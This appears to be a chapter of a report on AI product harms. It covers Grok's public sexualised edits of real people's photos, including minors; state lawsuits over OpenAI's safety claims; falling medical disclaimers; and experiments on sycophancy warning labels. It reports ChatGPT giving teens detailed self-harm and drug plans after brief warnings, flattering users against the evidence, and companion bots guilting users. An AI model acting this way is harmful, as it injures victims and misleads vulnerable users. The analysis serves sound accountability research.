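1. Someone posts a photograph of themselves or other people.
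2. A stranger replies to the post and asks Grok for an edit.
3. Grok's account posts the result in the same thread, where the person's friends, colleagues and followers may see it.
4. Other users copy the image, so deleting the first post no longer removes it.
5. The person in the photograph suffers injury to their reputation, safety or place in public life.

The injured person doesn't have to see the image, since the harm can come from other people seeing it.

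Several design choices made this fast and visible. X let anyone request an edit of anyone else's photo, at first without paying, and the result appeared in public instead of going to the requester first. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. Of the mentions that were replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the author of the original post. That figure covers every use of Grok, including harmless questions, but it shows how routinely people used it on other people's posts.

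Musk also drew attention to the feature by sharing a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day. The trend had already begun, so his post can't account for the whole increase.

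A sexualised image can humiliate someone even if nobody believes it is real. Viewers could see that Grok had posted these images, so an "AI-generated" label would have done little to help the people in them. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people affected by image-based sexual abuse, who described isolation and broken relationships as well as immediate distress.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, alleges in a lawsuit against xAI that Grok posted sexualised images of her, some with her hijab removed, beneath a photograph she had shared. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports her claim that police advised her to make her X account private. That might have prevented more edits, but it would also have reduced her audience as a writer.

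### How many images, and how many of children

The New York Times, where Conger and colleagues work, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, each estimated totals for the weeks of heaviest use. Bouchaud studied a slightly earlier week for the nonprofit AI Forensics. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted images over a single day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

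| Source and period | Method | Sexualised images | Images of minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million (41%), counting only women | No estimate |
| CCDH, 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 random images, scaled up to 4.6 million | About 3 million (65%) | About 23,000 sexualised images |
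| Bouchaud, 25 December to 1 January | An AI model labelled 20,000 images, with some manual checks | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, clothed or not |
| Oh, 24 hours in early January | Count of images from Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour | No estimate reported |

CCDH based its figure for children on 101 images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each represents about 230 images on X. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. Errors in judging age add more uncertainty, since neither software nor people can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture.

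CCDH's total of 3 million counts images rather than victims, and many of the images may show the same person. The group counted swimwear as revealing clothing, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the original photographs or determine consent, so some images may show adults who requested the edit themselves. The Times's lower figure leaves out men but still comes to about 200,000 images a day.

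Bouchaud's 2% includes children in ordinary clothes and 18-year-olds, so it is not a rate of child abuse. Bouchaud examined those images by hand and found that 30 of them, or 0.15% of the sample, showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. CCDH's rate was 0.5%, but its sample included the busiest days, which came after Bouchaud's sample ended.

### What X limited and what others found

X and xAI added three main limits in early 2026:

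1. On 8–9 January, X restricted image requests to Grok's account to paying users.
2. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that the companies blocked the feature in places where it was illegal.
3. By 19 March, xAI had restricted image generation in Grok's own app and website to paying subscribers.

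The first limit sharply reduced the number of images, but charging for edits only changes who can request them, and the editor will still make the same ones. The second limit addressed the hazard itself. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, called it "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

Reporters soon found gaps in the limit. Conger and colleagues wrote that Grok's account was refusing most requests of the kind X had named but still produced some other revealing images, and that the limit did not cover the separate app and website. Removal was also slow, with 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample still public on X on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*.

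Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happened next. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected 2 million of Grok's public conversations and analysed about 50,000 in which it had produced an image. A language model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or 3% of those analysed, the user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made one. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented.

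The second limit therefore failed repeatedly, but this study cannot show how much it helped. The researchers had no data from before January, and their 3% can't be compared with CCDH's 65% because their definition was much narrower. The true rate may also be higher than 3%, because they checked only 100 of the roughly 47,000 conversations that the model had not flagged. A single missed case among those 100 would suggest about 470 among all the unflagged conversations.

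In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok still hosted explicit AI-made images. Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) reported that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued in November.

### xAI's defence, and the cases against it

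On 23 November 2026, X's safety team said that both services ban sexual material showing minors and explicit pictures of real people who had not agreed to them, according to Popular AI. The team also said that users had deliberately got around the safeguards, and that the company had since tightened them and works with the police. Musk had written in January that Grok was supposed to allow partial nudity only for imaginary adults. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

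The users who asked for these images bear responsibility, and pursuing the worst of them would help, since nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases in Fontana and colleagues' sample. But the 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Banning each user after a first offence would have prevented at most 687 cases (45%) and would not have protected the people in the other 839.

The defence also resembles Pak'nSave's complaint about people who misused its recipe bot. Apps for faking nude images had existed for years, and Microsoft's checklist already listed faked intimate images as a danger. The misuse was foreseeable, so xAI had reason to test its safeguards against it before launch.

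The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". To protect minors, X focused mostly on age checks and access to the platform, which leaves out children whose pictures somebody else posted.

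Most of the official action was still unresolved in early December 2026:

- **European Union.** The European Commission had not decided its investigation of X. A separate EU ban on AI tools for faking nude images was just taking effect.
- **United Kingdom.** Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Its case against X continues, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) narrowed it in October to illegal content. Ofcom had made no findings by then. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
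- **Canada.** The privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.
- **US states.** California ordered xAI to stop in January (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, alleging that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful.
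- **Private lawsuits.** A federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The women may sue under pseudonyms because the court found their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Al-Khatahtbeh filed her own suit on 18 November.

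### What can protect someone who never opens the product

A warning beside the edit button reaches the person making the image, who already knows what it will show. A consent checkbox has a similar flaw, because it records only the user's word that they have permission, and the person in the photograph never sees it.

Satisfaction data can be misleading, because users who get the image they asked for will rate the feature highly even if the image harms someone else. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history, and did not mention the images. A team that tracked only engagement would have thought the launch was a success.

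Blocking the function protects even people who have never heard of Grok. Fontana and colleagues recommend a check before publication that considers the original photograph, the request and the result together, since an edit that is harmless in one picture can be abusive in another. Such a check will make mistakes. If X had blocked everything the researchers' model flagged, it would have wrongly stopped about 1,100 conversations, or 2% of the total. Those users would each have lost a picture, which is a small loss compared with the injury to someone shown in an abusive image that gets through.

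It is hard to check whether the person in a photograph has consented to an edit. A group of 35 US attorneys general asked xAI to let all X users control whether Grok can edit their content (DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). Editing should be off by default, or the setting will protect only people who find it. Even then, the setting gives control to whoever posted the photograph, so a child in a school picture who has no account can't use it. X could limit edits of faces to users who prove with a live selfie that the face is theirs, but it would then have to collect scans of their faces.

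**Limiting distribution** reduces the damage when the other measures fail. Grok could send each result privately to the requester, which would keep it out of the victim's thread and force an abuser to publish it separately. However, the abuser could still publish it, and outsiders would find it harder to discover images made privately. Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

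**Reporting and removal** must work for people without an account. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which researchers reported some intimate images to X as non-consensual nudity and others as breaches of copyright. X promptly removed the images reported for copyright, but removed none of the others within three weeks. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that when she reported the images of her, they disappeared from her view but stayed visible to everyone else.

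If that is true, the reporting tool didn't reduce the harm and made it harder for her to track. A team can test for this failure by reporting an image and then looking for it from a different account and a logged-out browser. The form should also accept one report for several copies and let X block new uploads that match. False reports are a risk, since a politician could report an embarrassing but genuine photograph to get it removed. X could hide a reported image from everyone while a person reviews it, and restore it if the report is wrong.

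### Harms that build up slowly

The people in these images could often identify the picture that had hurt them and the date, but stereotyping is harder to trace. In Bouchaud's sample, an AI model judged 92% of the women but only 40% of the men to be under 30. A single picture of a young woman would not reveal this pattern, which appears only across many images. The pattern also partly reflects which photographs users chose and what they asked for.

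A team could find a gap that large before launch by generating pictures of 50 women and 50 men. It is much harder to find out how the pictures affect the people who see them. Viewers also get their ideas about women from films, advertising and other companies' apps, and those ideas may take years to change. Researchers can test how a sycophantic chatbot affects people's relationships by giving it to some people and not others, but they can't keep a comparison group from seeing images that circulate widely.

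Loss of trust in images is even harder to measure, because the harm can involve a real photograph. Once people know that fakes are easy to make, a violent partner can dismiss real evidence of abuse as AI-generated. The company that made the editor has no faulty output to inspect, and a victim whom nobody believed has no reason to report the case to the company.

A launch checklist works poorly for these harms because a team fills it in on one date, for one product, usually after a short trial. Each image adds almost nothing to the total, so the harm is scored as minor and may drop off the list. Regulators have already found this kind of gap in a product whose maker could study its own users. In November 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had inadequately assessed the effect of recommending a series of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or body image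 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

Outside evidence would help. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, notes that the Commission criticised Meta's assessment partly for failing to consider such evidence about children on its services. X refused Fontana and colleagues' request for data, so they had to collect it through their own accounts. A company could instead give independent researchers a random sample of its product's outputs every few months. It could also pay for a survey, before launch and every year afterwards, to measure how often people reject genuine photographs as fake. The survey couldn't show how much of any change came from one product, but the company would learn of any fall in trust while it could still change the design.

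## Telling users which uses are safe

People's beliefs about a product depend partly on how its maker describes it. Companies sometimes describe the same chatbot differently in their adverts, app-store listing, terms of use and the line under the text box. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about how safe ChatGPT is.

### What the states call misleading

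The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October under their own states' consumer protection laws. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. Oregon followed on 17 November.

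Unlike the families' lawsuits, these cases centre on what OpenAI told people. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in the state prompted its suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

The table lists the main statements in dispute. The entries for Florida come from the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The entries for the eight states come from *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* by Bernard and Hendrix (2026), who found long identical passages in the eight complaints.

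| What OpenAI conveyed | Who objects | Why they call it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Florida | ChatGPT has helped people plan violence and suicide |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Florida | Parents get alerts only if they link accounts, and then only in "limited situations" |
| The app suits ages 12+ or 13+ | Eight states | The rating adds to a false appearance of safety |
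| ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" | Eight states | It has given poor tax advice and dangerous medical advice |
| It can help run a 2,000-acre farm or a family business | Florida | The adverts don't disclose that it makes mistakes |
| It can help people manage their healthcare | Florida | In a trial, chatbots did not help people work out what was wrong |
| It is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts" | Florida | Courts have fined lawyers who cited cases it invented |
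| OpenAI would give more computing power to safety research | Eight states | It did not keep the pledge |

Some of these statements are much more likely than others to affect what users do. A parent choosing an app has probably never heard of the computing pledge, and "core to our mission" is too vague to rely on. The age rating matters more because a phone's parental controls can use it to block apps. In an earlier suit over TikTok's own "12+" rating, Iowa argued that the rating got the app past parental controls on Apple devices (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Sues TikTok for Misleading Parents*). If an app's rating is too low, controls set to block apps for older children would not block it. A 12+ rating for ChatGPT would also conflict with OpenAI's own minimum age of 13.

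Florida's evidence is uneven. Its complaint relies largely on news articles and other public reports, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Florida cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news, but that figure doesn't show how often they are wrong about medicine. Florida also alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check of any kind, although OpenAI had been estimating users' ages from their behaviour since January.

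### OpenAI's reply and the Oregon suit

In response to the eight states' lawsuit, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It mentioned parental controls and break reminders. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). When Florida opened a separate criminal case over a university shooting, OpenAI said ChatGPT had only provided information already widely available online.

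The reply to the eight states shows that OpenAI has safeguards, but not whether the company described them accurately. An imperfect product can be lawful if its maker is honest about the flaws.

Oregon's suit tests that point because the state sued after the teen version was released. The state alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm parental consent and that teenagers can easily bypass the new safeguards. It also alleges that the teen version did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. If so, the teen version could make some families less safe, because a parent who expects an alert may stop checking. Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion and stronger safeguards.

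None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI's statements were misleading. Florida's requests include an order that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC. OpenAI could obey that order by changing its adverts without changing the chatbot. Iowa also complains of missing restrictions and warnings (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*), and adding restrictions would require changing the product.

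### Five descriptions of one chatbot

A user who wanted to know whether to ask ChatGPT about an illness or a personal crisis could look in at least five places. OpenAI revises these pages often, and the phrases below come from versions it published in late 2025 and early 2026.

| Place | Medical use | Emotional use |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Not a "substitute for professional advice", and not for diagnosis or treatment | Only the general rule about professional advice |
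| Usage policies | No "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement | No promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating |
| ChatGPT Health | Meant to "support, not replace" medical care. Users can connect their medical records | Mostly about records, test results, diet and exercise |
| App Store listing | Offers "tailored advice" | Suggests talking through a tough situation |
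| On-screen notice | "Check important info" | The same words |

The App Store listing promotes "tailored advice", which the usage policies restrict. OpenAI could reply that the policy covers only advice that needs a licence, while the listing is about things like travel plans, but a user with a worrying blood test can't be expected to work that out. OpenAI invites that user to connect the result to ChatGPT Health and ask about it, the usage policies suggest involving a professional, and the on-screen notice doesn't explain how to check the answer.

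Users get less guidance on emotional use. The listing encourages people to discuss their troubles, and the policies rule out the most dangerous requests. But someone who confides in ChatGPT every night for months would not learn from any of these phrases when to seek other help.

### What a usable statement contains

A statement that helps someone decide whether to use a product has six parts: who it is for, the task, the conditions it needs, its known failures, the uses to avoid, and what to do instead. Makers of medical devices already have to provide most of this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to examine photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. The table compares the FDA's published information about IDx-DR with Microsoft's Transparency Note for its Azure OpenAI service, a document that explains how the service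 works and where it fails.

| Part | IDx-DR | Azure OpenAI Transparency Note |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Health workers testing adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy | Companies that build products on the models |
| Task | Detect retinopathy that is more than mild | Many, including chat, summaries and writing code |
| Conditions | Photographs from one named model of camera | Human oversight and limits on inputs and outputs, as advice |
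| Known failures | In a trial, it missed 12.6% of cases and wrongly flagged 10.5% of people without the condition | False, biased or offensive output, described in words |
| Uses to avoid | Several groups, including pregnant patients and people with persistent loss of vision | Uses that could seriously injure someone, such as diagnosing patients |
| What to do instead | Send positive cases to an eye specialist and retest the others in 12 months | Mostly left to the customer |

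The device's description is more useful than Microsoft's note to the person deciding whether to use the product, since a nurse can tell from it whether to test the patient in the room. The failure rates also show why a negative result can be wrong. Microsoft's note is helpful to a developer, and its warning against diagnosis is clear. But Microsoft wrote it for its customers, so a patient using a product built on the service learns of the warning only if the customer who built the product passes it on.

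IDx-DR can have a precise label because it does one thing. A general chatbot has too many uses for anyone to write a six-part label for each, and nobody would read them. A company could still write labels for the few uses most likely to injure people, such as answering questions about medicines, and show each label when a user raises that subject.

Take the on-screen notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." For questions about medicines, a chatbot company could replace it with something like this:

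> This chatbot is for adults who want to understand a medicine they have been prescribed. It can explain the leaflet and help you prepare questions. It has no information about your other medicines or conditions unless you mention them. In our tests, [number] of every 100 answers about doses contained a serious error. Do not use it to start, stop, change or combine medicines. Ask a pharmacist or the person who prescribed the medicine. If someone may have taken too much, call poison control. If they are struggling to breathe or you can't wake them, call an ambulance.

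The number is the hardest part to supply because the company has to run the test first. Until a team has that number, it doesn't know enough to tell users that the task is safe.

This is too long to put beside every answer. The screen could show only "Do not change a dose because of this answer. Ask a pharmacist", with a link to the rest. Experiments are needed to find out whether people heed either version.

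A specific statement can still miss dangerous uses. The man who replaced his salt with bromide was not taking a medicine, so he would have had no reason to think this statement applied to him. Users may also assume that anything missing from the list is safe. The company should therefore base the list on what people ask the chatbot and what has gone wrong, and keep adding to it.

### Models that stopped adding medical disclaimers

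Chatbots' answers mentioned limits less and less often while lawyers were writing them into the terms. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted how many answers from models released since 2022 included a medical disclaimer. They gave the models 500 medical questions, and gave those that can read pictures 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin).

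| Type of input | Earliest models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

For written questions, the number of answers with a disclaimer fell from about 130 in every 500 to about five. Disclaimers were less common in answers about emergencies and drug interactions than in answers about mental health, although a wrong answer about a drug can injure someone within hours.

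The researchers counted a statement as a disclaimer only if it said the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor did not count, so some answers recorded as having no disclaimer may still have given this more useful instruction. The researchers also tested models rather than the full interface, where a general notice might still appear.

Researchers found that models that read images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Companies may have removed the disclaimers as their models improved. That would be reasonable if the remaining errors were rare and easy to spot, but a confident wrong answer is harder to notice when the model is usually right. Companies may also have removed them to compete for users, who tire of a chatbot that keeps repeating that it is not a doctor.

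No comparable count seems to exist for 2026 models. Restoring the old sentence to every answer would achieve little, since it was as vague as the on-screen notice. It would be more useful to count how often an answer about a dose names the specific danger and someone who can check the dose.

### Europe's rule on instructions

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover:

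- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- uses, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where relevant, how well it performs for particular groups of people
- the input data it needs
- how people should oversee it and maintain it

This is close to the six-part statement, and its requirement to state accuracy goes further than most Transparency Notes do. The main omission is advice on what a user should do instead.

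The rule has two large gaps for consumer chatbots. It covers only high-risk systems, such as software for prioritising emergency patients and AI in many medical devices, and a general chatbot usually isn't one. Its instructions go to "deployers", meaning organisations and professionals that use the system in their work, which excludes someone asking a chatbot about a rash at home. A different article entitles that person to know that they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious, but this disclosure doesn't cover which questions are safe to ask.

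Article 13 is also not yet in force for these systems. It was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can use it as a template in the meantime.

### Europe's new liability rule

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update can bring them under the new ones. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, as in the American product liability claims against OpenAI. In complex cases, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

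A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. To decide this, a court has to consider how the maker presented the product, including its labels and instructions, and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. An advert that shows a chatbot managing someone's healthcare could therefore raise the level of safety the maker has to provide. A clause against medical use would carry less weight if the company knew that millions of people asked medical questions.

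The directive also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Someone who developed a diagnosed illness after months of using a companion chatbot could claim for it, but not for upset or embarrassment alone. Proving that the chatbot caused the illness would be difficult, because people often start confiding in chatbots when they are already unwell.

It is unclear how far the directive covers bad advice. Its introductory text excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book. If a chatbot gives someone a wrong dose, the company could argue that the answer is information. The injured person could reply that the software generated the answer, so the fault lies in how the product works. Courts will have to settle this, and the first cases are probably years away.

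### When responsibility passes to the user

According to Opsahl, Iowa's attorney general quoted Sam Altman as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and "people having the agency". A reasonable argument for this is that adults take risks with ladders, alcohol and mountain paths, and a company that tried to prevent every bad decision would make its product useless to people who make good ones.

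People can choose to take a risk only if they know about it. A warning shifts some responsibility to users if it names the danger, reaches them before they act, and is one they are able to follow. An adult who is told not to change a dose without asking a pharmacist, has a pharmacist to ask, and changes it without asking is partly responsible for what follows. The same warning shifts little responsibility to a 13-year-old or someone in a manic episode, and none to a bystander.

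Guide 51's rule that a warning must not replace a safer design has parallels in law. According to the introductory text of the EU directive, a warning cannot make a defective product safe. The directive also bars companies from excluding liability in their terms, though a user's own fault can still reduce the compensation. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, similarly favors a safer design over a warning where the maker could reasonably have adopted that design.

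Marketing can also make a warning ineffective. *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973) concerned an antibiotic whose label warned of a fatal blood disease. The company had promoted the drug so heavily that doctors prescribed it for minor illnesses, and California's Supreme Court accepted that a jury could find the promotion had negated the warning. The states suing OpenAI make a similar argument about adverts that leave out its errors, and a California judge took a similar view of the name "Autopilot".

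Unlike a bottle of pills, a chatbot can also undermine its own warnings. Florida cites a case in which ChatGPT gave a user incorrect tax advice and added that they did "NOT need a CPA" (an accountant). It also cites a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then a detailed plan for taking drugs, severely restricting food or self-injury. A user who gets both has good reason to think the warning is a formality.

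Before launch, a team can check whether its chatbot helps with uses that the terms exclude. It can ask for help with each excluded use in ordinary language and count how often the chatbot complies. If the terms exclude treatment but the chatbot writes a schedule for tapering off a drug whenever someone asks, the company has to change either the chatbot or the terms. If the company decides to allow the use, it has to test the chatbot on it and publish how often the chatbot fails.

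## Experiments on warnings, reminders and added steps

Testing whether a warning works requires users, unlike counting how often a chatbot breaks its own terms. A team has to show the warning to some people, withhold it from others and compare what they do. Researchers have run experiments on labels, disclaimers and several kinds of friction, but most followed people for about an hour or less.

### How a flattering chatbot affects a quarrel

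The largest of the label experiments builds on earlier work about sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2026). In an example from The Decoder, someone hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

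Two experiments with 1,604 people then tested the effect of such replies. In one, participants read about a conflict and a chatbot's reply, and answered as if the conflict were theirs. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for only some participants.

| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic | Reading a reply | Live conversation |
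|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The live conversations are the better guide to ordinary use because people brought quarrels they cared about. In those conversations, the differences on the seven-point scales were about one point for belief in being right and half a point for willingness to repair the relationship. Willingness to repair was measured by what people said they should do, such as apologise, and nobody checked whether they did it.

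### Three labels on the same chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a label could protect people. They analysed data from 2,610 participants, who each talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. The model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". One group saw no label, and each of the others saw a different banner above the chat throughout the conversation.

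The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy label said that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The impact label repeated that warning and added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between a labelled group's average and the unlabelled group's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary).

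| Measure | Basic label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
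| Willingness to repair | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Even the largest of these effects, a *d* of −0.18, is small. A randomly chosen person who saw the label would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

The basic label had no detectable effect, probably because participants already knew they were talking to AI. The two stronger labels made them slightly more suspicious of the chatbot but did not reliably make them doubt themselves or want to make peace.

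Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations for this gap. People may use a label when they deliberately judge the chatbot, but sycophancy works by making them feel understood. They may accept that flattery sways other people but doubt that it sways them. Or the label may lead them to falsely believe they understand the system, which makes them rely on it more. The experiment partly supports the first explanation, since no label reduced how understood and cared for people felt. It did not test the other two.

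The gap may also be narrower than the paper's title suggests. The impact label changed belief in being right by almost as much as it changed trust in performance (−0.09 against −0.11), but only the change in trust was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for belief in being right runs from −0.20 to +0.02. That range includes reductions larger than 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had considered worth detecting, so they can't rule out a small but useful benefit.

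Even at the most favourable end of the range, a label would cancel only about a third of sycophancy's effect on people's belief that they were right. In the live conversations studied by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised that belief by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging by the published confidence interval. The comparison between the two experiments is rough because Ibrahim and colleagues had no group that used a non-sycophantic chatbot.

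Labels work better against false news, where fact-checkers' warnings reduce belief in the stories they mark. Discounting a chatbot's approval is harder and less pleasant than discounting a false story, because it requires people to reconsider their own behaviour.

### Disclaimers on advice about health and money

In a smaller study of disclaimers on advice, *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages about finance, medicine or AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small text at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Each person saw about ten passages, and the study collected 378 sets of ratings from 1 to 5.

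Participants trusted the passages, giving them an average rating of 3.94. They rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 when it was in bold at the end, 3.26 in a banner and 3.23 in small text, but these differences were not significant. Some wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest about its limits, which increased their confidence in it.

The ratings of influence are hard to interpret, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12. They may have been guessing or rating something else. Most participants were highly educated, and none had to make a decision, although the paper's subtitle refers to overconfidence in "high-stakes decisions".

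The study therefore supports the label experiment only weakly. Both results are consistent with a general notice changing little, but Todkar measured only self-reports. The comments about honesty are worth following up with a larger experiment that counts how many people act on a wrong answer with and without the disclaimer.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, argued that regularly reminding users that a chatbot is not human, as New York and California require, may fail or even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument.

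Users who get attached to a chatbot usually know it is artificial, and some confide in it because it can't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so reminding these users that the chatbot isn't human could strengthen their attachment instead of weakening it. The reminder could also hurt isolated people whose only source of support is the chatbot. The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, this could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

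Other research supports their starting point. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) found in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that knowing a companion was artificial did not protect users from guilt, grief or distress. The predicted harm from reminders is plausible but untested, as there seems to be no published trial comparing companion chatbot users who got timed reminders with those who didn't.

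One reason to keep reminders is what companion chatbots write to users. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which followed 16 young adults, one companion told a user it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Participants said they felt obliged to look after their companions. A reminder that software has no feelings to hurt would address that kind of message more directly than a reminder that the companion is "not human".

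How people see a chatbot may also matter. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant overall effect on people's social lives, but that its effects were linked to how human the chatbot seemed to them. If a reminder could make a chatbot seem less human, it might reduce the chatbot's influence. Some people, especially young children, may also not know what they are talking to.

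Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want research on the best wording and on whether reminders affect dependence. Until then, the safest course is probably to tell users clearly at the start that they are talking to an AI, make sure the chatbot answers truthfully when asked, and stop it from claiming needs of its own. Where the law allows, a company could hold back a scheduled reminder while a user is describing a crisis, though its software will miss some crises.

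### Breaks and time limits

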